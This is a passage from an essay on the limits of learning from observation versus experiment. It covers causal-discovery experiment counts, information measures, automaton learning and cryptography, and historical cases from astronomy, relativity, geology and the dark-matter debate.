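Any two variables' numbers differ in at least one binary digit, so at least one run randomizes one variable and not the other. The fourth run is passive observation, which is needed because the first three all randomize variable 7 and so can't show whether anything affects it. With only seven variables, the experimenter could number them 0 to 6 and skip the passive run.

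The reduction in experiments depends on being able to randomize half the variables at once. If the experimenter can randomize only two at a time, a system of eight variables requires five experiments.

### What hidden causes do to the count

Lighting the left lamp is enough to show which of the two lamps controls the other, unless a hidden switch could be controlling both, in which case someone may have to light the right lamp too.

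With hidden causes, each variable in a pair needs a run in which the experimenter randomizes it and not the other. The binary scheme doesn't provide this for every pair. It randomizes variable 1 only in run 3, which also randomizes variable 3, so it never tests the effect of 1 on 3. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) gives a scheme that works, which randomizes every variable in the same number of runs but no two variables in exactly the same runs. With five runs, each variable can be randomized in a different pair of runs, and there are ten such pairs, enough for up to ten variables. Four runs give only six pairs, so eight variables need five runs.

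This scheme reveals which variables affect which, but not always whether an effect is direct. Suppose that exercise affects appetite, appetite affects weight, and an unrecorded gene affects both appetite and weight. To test whether exercise also affects weight directly, one would normally compare people with the same appetite. But appetite is a collider between exercise and the gene, so among people with the same appetite, exercise is related to the gene and therefore to weight. The experimenter has to intervene on appetite as well as exercise. In a linear system, one can instead measure the effect that runs through appetite and subtract it, so Hyttinen and colleagues' scheme finds the whole graph among the recorded variables, even with feedback.

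Without linearity, the experimenter may have to control every variable that could lie between a cause and its effect. According to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023), finding the whole graph then takes N experiments in the worst case, even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results. Randomizing many variables together no longer reduces the number of experiments needed.

| Variables | No hidden causes, one at a time | No hidden causes, many at once | Hidden causes, all effects | Hidden causes, direct effects only |
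|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 19,999 | 15 | 17 | 20,000 |

*Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the kind of scheme behind the fourth column is sufficient and necessary for finding all effects, direct or indirect, in systems without feedback. Doctors and engineers often want to know only these effects. But the last row is roughly the number of human genes that code for proteins, and running 17 experiments on 20,000 genes would mean randomizing thousands of them independently in the same cells. Nobody can do this, and few cells would survive it.

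### Guessing right and confirming it

These are worst-case numbers, and a lucky or well-informed experimenter can do much better. Suppose one lamp in a string of 1,000 is the source, and each of the others copies its neighbour on the source's side, with occasional errors. The records show that neighbours are linked, but any of the 1,000 lamps could be the source. An experimenter can set a lamp near the middle by hand and see which neighbours respond. If only the right-hand neighbour does, the source is to the left. The experimenter can then repeat the test in the middle of the remaining lamps, halving the string each time, and find the source in at most nine experiments.

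Someone who had guessed the source correctly would need only one experiment, in which both neighbours respond. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) shows that, with single-variable experiments and no hidden causes, confirming a correct guess requires intervening on at least one end of every reversible arrow, the kind that Jahn and colleagues counted. Some strategies that start from the passive records never need more than about log N times as many experiments as confirming a correct guess would.

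Suppose eight variables are all linked to one another. Passive records leave 40,320 possible causal orders. Any arrow between successive variables in the true order could be reversed on its own without changing how well the order fits the records, so confirming a correct guess takes four single-variable experiments. An unlucky search without a correct guess could take seven. If those four variables can be randomized together, one experiment is enough to confirm the guess. At least one is always needed, because the passive records are equally probable under all 40,320 orders.

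Experimenters who can tolerate some errors need fewer experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* considers experiments on single variables picked at random. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows pointing the wrong way shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of variables. In sparse graphs, which are probably more realistic, the guarantee is only that this share stays below a constant.

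### How much one experiment can reveal

Three experiments identify the right wiring among the 512 possibilities for Emadi's seven lamps, and no strategy can guarantee success with two. Each experiment fixes some lamps at chosen settings, and for each of the three second-row lamps it reveals at most one yes-or-no fact about the wiring. It therefore has at most eight possible results. Two experiments have 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of results, while three have 512. Emadi proves the general version:

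number of experiments ≥ log₂(number of rival accounts) ÷ log₂(number of possible results)

With 101 lamps, this gives 50 experiments, far more than the seven in the table for 100 variables. But the two counts use different units. Emadi counts each setting of the lamps as a separate experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues would count randomizing 50 lamps as one experiment, even though it can pass through 2^50 settings, so a small number of experiments in their sense can still take a lot of work.

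Some questions remain open after every experiment of this kind, as with the drug that may save some patients and kill as many others. Suppose a coin toss each evening decides whether a lamp is lit. A switch next to the lamp may do nothing, or it may reverse the result of the toss. Either way, the lamp is lit on half of all evenings with the switch up and half with it down. So no experiment on the switch or the lamp can settle whether tonight's lamp would have been dark with the switch in the other position. In Emadi's formula, the number of possible results is one, and its logarithm is zero. With 50 such lamps and switches, 50 bits stay missing. Someone who could also control the coin, or flip the switch twice in one evening without a new toss, would find out at once, but they would need access to what the model treats as chance.

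### Choosing the next experiment

An experimenter who can't do everything has to decide what to do next. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure based on Claude Shannon's theory of information. It is now usually called expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Uncertainty, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the hypotheses, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of one bit. Suppose a positive test result has a probability of 90% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. A positive result makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. A negative result makes the second hypothesis 90% likely and leaves the same uncertainty, so the test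 yields 0.53 bits either way. If the probabilities of a positive result are 60% and 40% instead, the remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the test yields 0.03 bits.

| Probability of a positive result under A | Under B | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The same formula applies to observation. If the three models of the two lamps are equally likely, reading another line of the records provides no information, and lighting the left lamp once provides 0.06 bits. Opening the panel and tracing the wires provides 1.58 bits, enough to remove all the uncertainty. The best next step may therefore be to observe something new rather than to intervene.

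Lindley's measure depends on what the experimenter already believes. The test that yields 0.53 bits for someone undecided yields only about 0.025 for someone who is already 99% sure of one hypothesis. The measure also ignores cost, so a cheap test that yields 0.1 bits may be a better choice than an expensive one that yields 0.5. Choosing the best single step can also go wrong, because some observations are informative only in combination. An encrypted note and its key, for example, might each yield nothing alone but reveal the whole message together. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes wide use of the measure, including in the design of experiments. However, *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) finds no universal agreement on what should count as a measure of information.

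A better reasoner can find the right explanation with far fewer experiments. Suppose 1,024 explanations of a disease fit all the existing records equally well, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Someone who tests the explanations one by one needs about 512 experiments on average. A better reasoner needs ten, because it finds experiments for which half of the remaining explanations predict yes and half predict no. If it also knows enough biology to narrow the list to eight equally likely explanations, it needs three.

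Noise increases the number of experiments needed. If each yes-or-no answer is right only 90% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, so resolving the ten bits needed to single out one of 1,024 explanations takes about 19 experiments or more. Richer measurements can greatly reduce that number. An experiment that records the activity of thousands of genes could separate all 1,024 explanations at once, if each predicted a different pattern. The reasoner can do without experiments only if what it already knows favours one explanation strongly enough to act on.

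### When an experiment fails, what is to blame?

These counts hold only if an experiment changes exactly what the experimenter meant to change. A drug intended to block one protein may also block another, so a surprising result may be due to the drug rather than a mistake in the causal graph. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued more generally in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a hypothesis predicts a result only in combination with other assumptions, about the instruments, the samples and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

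Duhem's own example was an experiment that found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists took this as proof that light does not consist of particles. Duhem replied that it refuted only one whole system of assumptions about light particles, including how water acts on them, and that someone might build a different system in which light still consists of particles.

Bayesians reply that the evidence can still shift belief in some of the assumptions much more than in others. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's *Scientific Reasoning* applies this to the chemist William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists, however, measured chlorine at 35.83. Suppose a chemist was 90% sure of Prout's hypothesis and, independently, 60% sure that the measurements were sound.

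| Account | Before | Probability of measuring 35.83 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prout right, measurements sound | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| Prout right, measurements faulty | 36% | 0.02 | 88% |
| Prout wrong, measurements sound | 6% | 0.01 | 7% |
| Prout wrong, measurements faulty | 4% | 0.01 | 5% |

The chemist's confidence in Prout's hypothesis falls only from 90% to 88%, while confidence in the measurements falls from 60% to 7%. So it could be reasonable to keep the hypothesis and blame the measurements, as many chemists did.

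The reply shows how to divide blame among the assumptions, but the division depends on the starting probabilities. A chemist who trusted the measurements more than Prout's hypothesis would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same number. The calculation also covers only the assumptions that someone has thought of. The table omits the assumption that all chlorine atoms weigh the same, which turned out to be false because chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

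More experiments are the usual remedy. If three measurement methods each have a 40% chance of being faulty, and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are faulty is 6.4%. A reasoner with a better memory for old results could check many of the assumptions without a laboratory, and might think of the mixture sooner. It would still need a separate test of each assumption that the old results left in doubt, so Duhem's problem adds to the number of experiments needed.

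### Asking and watching

Experiments can also save computation. The clearest proofs concern finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s.

In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns any such machine efficiently using two kinds of query. The first checks whether the machine accepts a particular string. The second proposes a complete model of the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string that the model classifies incorrectly.

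The algorithm looks for strings that leave the machine in different states. If the machine accepts one string and rejects another after the same ending is added to both, the two strings must have led to different states. Each time the learner proposes a wrong model, it discovers at least one state it had missed, so it proposes at most 99 wrong models of a machine with 100 states. In nature there is no teacher to correct the models, but the learner can check them against random examples. The final model is then very probably right about nearly all examples drawn the same way.

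Some machines are hard to learn exactly even when the learner can ask about particular strings. A lock that opens only for one 20-digit binary code can take about a million tries, unless someone supplies the code as a counterexample.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that any algorithm that could efficiently learn automata from random examples alone could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system, even if the algorithm's predictions were only slightly better than guessing. It could also be used to factor certain products of two large primes and to recognise which numbers are squares in arithmetic with remainders.

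Anyone can encrypt messages with an RSA public key, so a learner can produce any number of encrypted 0s and 1s, each labeled with the bit it encrypts. If the examples are written in a suitable form, a fairly small automaton with the secret key built in gives the correct labels. A learner that could predict the labels of new examples would therefore be decrypting messages without the secret key.

The examples contain enough information, because a learner with unlimited time could go through every automaton of the right size and keep one that fits. The only obstacle is how long that search would take, as with the encrypted page in the first section. Angluin's learner avoids the search by submitting strings of its own choice, including strings that no sender would produce, and using the responses to work out the machine's states.

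### Do the cryptographic assumptions still stand?

Kearns and Valiant's proof that learning is hard assumes that at least one of their three problems is hard. A factoring method would solve all three if its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. Such a method would refute that assumption even if it were too slow to threaten any real key, but a faster attack on keys of one size would not.

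The results published in autumn 2026 do not refute the assumptions. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that attacks on an old key length have become cheaper, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Six papers from Google Research proved the running time of the number field sieve, an existing factoring method, without unproven assumptions. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), they do not contain a faster method. On 28 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published factoring algorithm from any AI laboratory and said the laboratories' published theoretical results were about other problems.

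The unpublished results are harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement names no algorithm. The statement describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, but that wouldn't rule out a factoring method that is fast in the mathematical sense yet impractical. Nobody has publicly refuted the three assumptions, but there is less reason to trust them than a year ago.

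The case for a gap between watching and asking can rest on problems other than factoring. Kearns and Valiant's argument also works for other public-key systems if a small automaton can do the decryption. Some systems based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) decrypt a message by adding up multiples of its numbers and keeping only a remainder. An automaton can do this by storing its position in the message and the running remainder. The main new US standard for exchanging keys is lattice-based, and Anthropic and OpenAI report that their findings don't affect the new standards. If lattice encryption is secure, learning automata from random examples remains hard even if someone has found a fast way to factor.

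This hardness is also a worst case, since the proof uses automata with secret keys built into them. The proof shows only that no efficient method of learning from random examples works for every automaton, whereas Angluin's query method does. A cell or a weather system wasn't designed to hide its rules, so a good reasoner might learn them from examples much more easily.

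## Sciences that had to rely on observation

Astronomers could not experiment on the planets. They still worked out how the planets are arranged and found one that nobody had noticed, though some of the answers took centuries.

### Three arrangements of the planets

Around 1600 there were three serious accounts of how the planets move. Ptolemy's, from the second century, put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move round a small circle whose centre moved round a larger one. Nicolaus Copernicus's, published in 1543, put the Sun at the centre. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise in the 1580s, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

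The systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho could all put the planets in the same places in the sky. Mars appears in the direction of the sum of two arrows, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Copernicus and Tycho used the same arrows and disagreed only about whether the Sun or the Earth stays still. Ptolemy in effect added the arrows in the opposite order, with the Sun-to-Mars arrow tracing the large circle, which gives the same sum. (His circles had different sizes, but enlarging both by the same factor doesn't change the planet's direction.) *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013) demonstrates this equivalence for simplified versions of the systems. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) recounts that Johannes Kepler compared Tycho's and Copernicus's systems to two ways of drawing a circle, turning the compass on the paper or holding the compass still and turning the paper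 under it.

The full versions differed in accuracy, but accuracy was a poor guide to which was true. Real orbits are not quite circles, and Ptolemy allowed for this by shifting two points of his model by equal distances. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, calculates that shifts in the ratio 5 to 3 would have made the model much more precise and perhaps delayed its rejection, even though the theory was wrong.

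Distances offered a better test, because Mars is always further away than the Sun in Ptolemy's system but sometimes comes closer in the other two. *Structure de l'univers* (2015) describes how Tycho tried to find the distance of Mars from its parallax, the small shift in its position when people look from different places. That shift is never more than about 24 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and Tycho's positions were good to only about 60, so his data were too weak for the test. Even that accuracy was some five times better than a leading contemporary managed, and according to *Astrometry during the past 2000 years* (2011) it took twenty years and support worth one or two per cent of the Danish king's income.

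In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so people should never see most of its lit side. But the systems of Copernicus and Tycho had the same distances between the Sun, Moon and planets, so Galileo's observations of these bodies could not distinguish the two, as Graney (2008) points out in *The Naked Eye Stars as Data Supporting Galileo's Copernican Views*.

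Copernicus's system, in which the Earth moves, predicted that nearby stars should shift slightly over the year, while Tycho's, in which the Earth stays still, did not. Nobody could see such a shift. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away. But to Tycho the brightest stars looked about 120 arcseconds wide, twice the largest yearly shift that he could have missed. If the Earth moved, such a star would have to be at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit. The apparent width was an optical illusion, but nobody knew that yet. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) describes the debate in 1651, when only these two systems were still in contention. The missing shift favoured Tycho's, so a careful astronomer could reasonably have leaned towards the wrong system.

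| Year | Observation | Size of the effect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1610 | Phases of Venus (Galileo) | Visible in a small telescope | Ptolemy |
| 1728 | Yearly tilt of starlight due to the Earth's speed (James Bradley) | 20 arcseconds | Tycho |
| 1838 | Yearly shift of a nearby star (Friedrich Bessel) | 0.3 arcseconds | Tycho |

Most astronomers had accepted a moving Earth before 1728, because Isaac Newton's laws of 1687 explained the planets' orbits by the pull of a Sun far heavier than the Earth. Observed positions alone could not have settled the question. A follower of Tycho could attach the stars to the Sun and have them all circle a fixed Earth once a year, which would reproduce even the yearly shifts in the stars' positions that Bradley and Bessel measured. Newton's laws of motion made this model very hard to believe, and he supported those laws with experiments on colliding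 pendulums.

### An unseen planet, twice

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. This was Duhem's problem again, since either the laws or the list of planets could be wrong. Bessel had already considered changing the law of gravity, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014). Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated from Uranus's motion where that planet must be. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) notes that Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

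Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun slowly advances, and in 1859 he found that the known planets explained all but 38 arcseconds a century of this motion. (Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43.) Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and a country doctor soon reported seeing one cross the Sun. As *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts, Le Verrier admitted that this object was too light to explain Mercury's motion but went on believing in the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Vulcan did not appear when astronomers predicted it would.

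The anomalies alone could not show whether a planet or a new law was responsible, but one record was more informative than the other. Uranus ran ahead of its expected motion until it overtook Neptune in the early 1820s, then fell behind. This gave a clue to the direction of the unseen planet, but less information about the rest of its orbit, because a heavier planet further out would have had much the same effect on Uranus. Le Verrier's predicted planet was 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and had about 36 times the Earth's mass, while Neptune is 30 times as far and has 17 times the mass.

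Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian theory predicted, and that single number fits several causes. A small planet, a ring of dust, a slightly flattened Sun or a different law of gravity could each produce it. In 1894 Asaph Hall calculated that gravity would account for the excess if it weakened with the distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. But Hall's law would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown had worked out the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule that out.

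Astronomers could also look for Vulcan. Neptune had been easy to miss because it is faint and slow, and several people, including Galileo, had recorded it as a star. But a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury would have been bright enough to show up during total eclipses, so each eclipse photograph without one was evidence against Vulcan. By 1908, photographs from Lick Observatory in California had almost ruled out a planet of the necessary size, though dust near the Sun was still a popular explanation for Mercury's motion.

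Sometimes an anomaly has neither kind of cause. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) gives the example of a slow change in the Moon's orbit caused by the tides. *Search for a Solution of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2007) compared an unexplained drift in the motion of two space probes with the cases of Neptune and Mercury, but in 2012 Slava Turyshev and colleagues traced the drift to heat that the probes gave off unevenly. Astronomers looking for another planet beyond Neptune found Pluto in 1930, but it was luck that it lay about six degrees from a predicted position. Pluto was far too light to have caused the supposed anomalies that had prompted the search, and these disappeared once data from Voyager 2 gave a better estimate of Neptune's mass.

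Astronomers still use Le Verrier's method to find unseen bodies. Župić (2026), in *Gaia Data Release 4*, lists 26 stars whose motion reveals a black hole, 23 of them previously unknown. Each dark companion is more than five times as heavy as the Sun and more than twice as heavy as the star that circles it. An ordinary star of that mass would be easy to see, so these motions have far fewer possible explanations than Mercury's did.

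### What supported general relativity, and when

Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion in November 1915. In general relativity, a planet's orbit turns on each revolution by

6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²)) radians

where G is the strength of gravity, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 revolutions a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, and the formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit.

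Records of Mercury's orbit therefore contained evidence for general relativity before the theory existed. They also favoured it over Einstein's own 1913 draft, which predicted an extra shift in the orbit of only 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein cited an observed value of 45, give or take 5. We can roughly estimate how strongly this favoured relativity over other explanations, such as a dust cloud of unknown mass. If the cloud could equally well have produced any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, it had a one in ten chance of producing one in the observed range. The likelihood ratio in favour of relativity is then at most about 10 to 1, or a little over three bits. This is useful evidence, but someone with strong doubts about curved space and time could reasonably have kept them.

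The theory also predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Assuming that light falls under Newtonian gravity gives half as much, which is roughly what Einstein had predicted in 1911. Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer in Berlin, examined old eclipse photographs from the search for Vulcan, but they were unsuitable for measuring such small shifts. He then travelled to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war had broken out and the Russians interned him. If he had measured the bending accurately, the result would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time.

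Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919.

| Telescope | Bending in arcseconds |
|---|---|
| Sobral, Brazil, small lens | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe, off West Africa | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, larger lens | 0.93 |

The larger telescope at Sobral had lost its focus, so the astronomers set its result aside. Critics later suspected that they rejected it because it agreed with the half value, but a remeasurement of the same plates in 1979 gave 1.55 ± 0.34. The ranges in the table are "probable errors", which should contain the true value only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Príncipe photographs favour 1.75 over the half value by only about 4 to 1, and most of the evidence came from one small lens in Brazil. Lick Observatory's expedition to the 1922 eclipse obtained 1.72, which made the case for 1.75 much stronger.

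Popular accounts differ on how long Einstein waited for the eclipse test. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book about AI risk, uses him as an example of how much a good thinker can learn from little data, and gives the wait as eight years. That figure counts from his 1911 prediction, which was wrong by a factor of two. The test took place three and a half years after he finished the theory.

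General relativity also predicts that clocks run faster higher up, by about one part in 10^16 for each metre. No instrument of 1915 could have detected this on Earth. Later experiments, in which people chose where the clocks went, did detect it. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured it in 1960 with gamma rays in a 22.5-metre tower at Harvard, using an effect in crystals that Rudolf Mössbauer had discovered two years earlier. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks round the world on airliners. The eastbound clocks lost 59 nanoseconds and the westbound clocks gained 273, against predictions of a loss of 40 ± 23 and a gain of 275 ± 21.

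According to the physicist Neil Ashby's history of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a test satellite called NTS-2, launched in June 1977, carried a device that could correct its clock for relativity. Engineers kept the device switched off at first because some people doubted that the correction was necessary. For about 20 days the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in 10^12, or 38 microseconds a day. The prediction was 446.5 parts, and the engineers switched the correction on. The same online supplement is therefore wrong to say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, but the builders did prepare for both outcomes.

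The clock tests can't distinguish Einstein's theory from any other theory in which nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration, because all such theories predict the same clock rates. Mercury's orbit and the bending of light are better tests of Einstein's particular equations.

### What astronomers borrowed from laboratories

However long astronomers watched the planets, they could not have learned what any of them weighs. The Sun's pull depends on its mass multiplied by G. If every mass were twice as large and G half as large, all the orbits would be exactly the same. Henry Cavendish resolved this in 1798 by measuring the pull between lead balls with a torsion balance, which *A History of Dark Matter* (2016) credits to John Michell. Measurements of this kind give the value of G, and the Earth's mass follows from its radius R and the acceleration g of falling objects:

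M = g × R² ÷ G = 9.81 × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ÷ (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ kg

In 1774 Nevil Maskelyne measured how far a Scottish mountain pulled a plumb line sideways, and Charles Hutton used the result and the estimated density of the rock to calculate that the Earth is 4.5 times as dense as water. This natural experiment came fairly close to the modern value of 5.51, and Cavendish later came closer with 5.45.

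Astronomers learned what stars are made of in a similar way. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen heated salts in a flame and matched the bright lines in the light of sodium to dark lines in sunlight. Some lines had no match, and astronomers proposed new elements to explain them, much as they had proposed the planets Neptune and Vulcan to explain unexpected orbits. They attributed a yellow line in the Sun's light to helium, which William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. They also attributed green lines from glowing clouds of gas to an element they called "nebulium", but in 1927 Ira Bowen used laboratory measurements to show that these lines come from oxygen that has lost two electrons.

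Relativity also owes something to laboratory experiments. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the speed of light. Djajadikerta writes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that this result did not favor Einstein's first theory of relativity over Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which initially explained the known experiments about as well.

### Traces of the past

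Geologists and palaeontologists study events that nobody can repeat. The philosopher Carol Cleland argues, in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland 2001) and in Cleland (2002), that their methods differ from those of experimental scientists because they face different problems. She disagrees with some scientists, who consider this work inferior to experimental science because the events can't be repeated.

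The argument relies on what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a stone breaks a window, glass scatters across the floor, and a few of the pieces are enough to show that the window broke. But knowing that someone threw a stone doesn't show that the window will break, because somebody might catch the stone. An experimenter who wants to predict a result therefore has to control everything that could interfere, but someone studying the past can keep looking for traces until they find one that fits one hypothesis much better than its rivals. SERC's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, a page from a science education centre, calls such a trace a "smoking gun".

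In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues reported unusually high amounts of iridium in clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust, so this suggested an asteroid impact, but some geologists thought volcanoes could have produced it. Others then found quartz grains of the same age with damage from a violent shock, and in 1991 researchers identified a huge crater in Mexico as the impact site. Geologists could interpret the quartz partly because they had seen the same damage at nuclear test sites.

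The philosopher Derek Turner replied that an event can leave many traces without leaving enough to work out what happened. Erosion and decay destroy traces, and those that survive may fit several hypotheses equally well. Researchers can't settle the matter by repeating the event under different conditions, as an experimenter could. Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example of a lost fact, but in 2010 two teams inferred the colours of feathered dinosaurs by comparing microscopic pigment bodies in their fossils with those of living birds.

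Cleland was right to be optimistic about that case, but the case doesn't refute Turner's general point. Better instruments and reasoning can reveal overlooked traces only if those traces still exist, and nobody can be sure in advance whether they do.

### Dark matter or different gravity

Astronomers now face the choice between Neptune and Vulcan on a much larger scale, a comparison that *Dark Matter* (2024) also draws. The outer parts of galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them. Most physicists infer that there is invisible dark matter, which would make up about 85% of all matter. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983, instead makes gravity stronger where it is very weak. If Newton's law gives an acceleration g_N, the true acceleration g in MOND is

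g ≈ g_N, where g_N is much larger than a₀

g ≈ √(a₀ × g_N), where g_N is much smaller than a₀

MOND's acceleration constant, a₀, is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², about 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. In *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026) say MOND has had unparalleled success in predicting how disc galaxies rotate. They also note that Saturn's orbit lacks a small deviation predicted by the standard versions of MOND. According to *Dark Matter*, no proposed change to gravity convincingly reproduces all the anomalies.

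Wide binaries are pairs of stars thousands of times further apart than the Earth and the Sun. The two stars pull on each other weakly enough for MOND to matter, and there is too little dark matter nearby to affect their orbits. MOND predicts that they orbit about 20% faster than Newton's law allows, as if gravity were 1.4 times as strong. But one orbit takes around a million years, so astronomers see each pair at a single moment and have to combine data from many pairs.

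Studies of wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit far apart, disagree about whether gravity departs from Newton's law at low acceleration. In January 2026, *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) reported from 36 pairs that gravity was about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, reanalysed the same pairs and got 1.00, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. When they estimated the true distances between the stars with a method closer to the original, they got 1.56. Chae, Park and Yoon (2026), in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, replied that the Newtonian result came from either a fatal error in the code or arbitrarily enlarged measurement errors. Both sides have the same data, so checking the calculations should settle this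 part of the dispute.

A hidden third star can also pull on one member of a pair and make the pair seem to orbit too fast. Cookson and colleagues removed such systems as far as they could and found Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. Boufourou (2026), in *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test*, simulated stars that obey Newton's law exactly. When 20% to 30% of the systems had a hidden third star, a method like the one behind earlier reports of an anomaly made gravity look 1.08 to 1.13 times as strong as it was, while two other methods gave at most 1.04. But *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) addresses the criticisms about hidden stars and still finds the anomaly.

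Studies that measured speeds more precisely favour Newton's theory, but not decisively. Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*, fitted Newtonian orbits to 64 of 69 pairs, but cite an estimate that a clear answer needs at least 180 pairs. Saad and Ting (2026), in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries*, found that 57 pairs disagree with MOND by 2.5 or 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the version of the theory.

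A clear Newtonian result would be strong evidence against the usual versions of MOND, but it would not show that dark matter exists. Physicists are looking for dark matter with LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector containing ten tons of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground. They can shield the xenon from other particles, but they can't switch the dark matter on and off, so they have to wait for it to interact with the xenon. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports a single event that is hard to explain without dark matter. Known sources would produce a result this striking about 0.5% of the time, and the team does not claim a discovery.

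On 2 December 2026, the European Space Agency released new data on wide binaries in a catalogue based on 66 months of observations by its Gaia satellite (CNRS, *Gaia DR4*, 2026). Boufourou expects the catalogue to reduce the statistical uncertainty in the strength of gravity to less than 0.005, so that the choice of method will matter far more than the number of stars. Before the release, Boufourou therefore wrote down which pairs of stars to include, how to analyse them and what results would support each side.

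## Observational studies checked against randomized trials

In medicine and economics, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of the same treatment in two ways. An observational study compares people who happened to receive the treatment with people who didn't, while a randomized trial assigns the treatment by chance. Random assignment rules out confounders, so the gap between the two estimates measures the error in the observational one. This measure is imperfect because the trial also has sampling error and may enrol different people or give the treatment differently.

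### Hormones and heart disease

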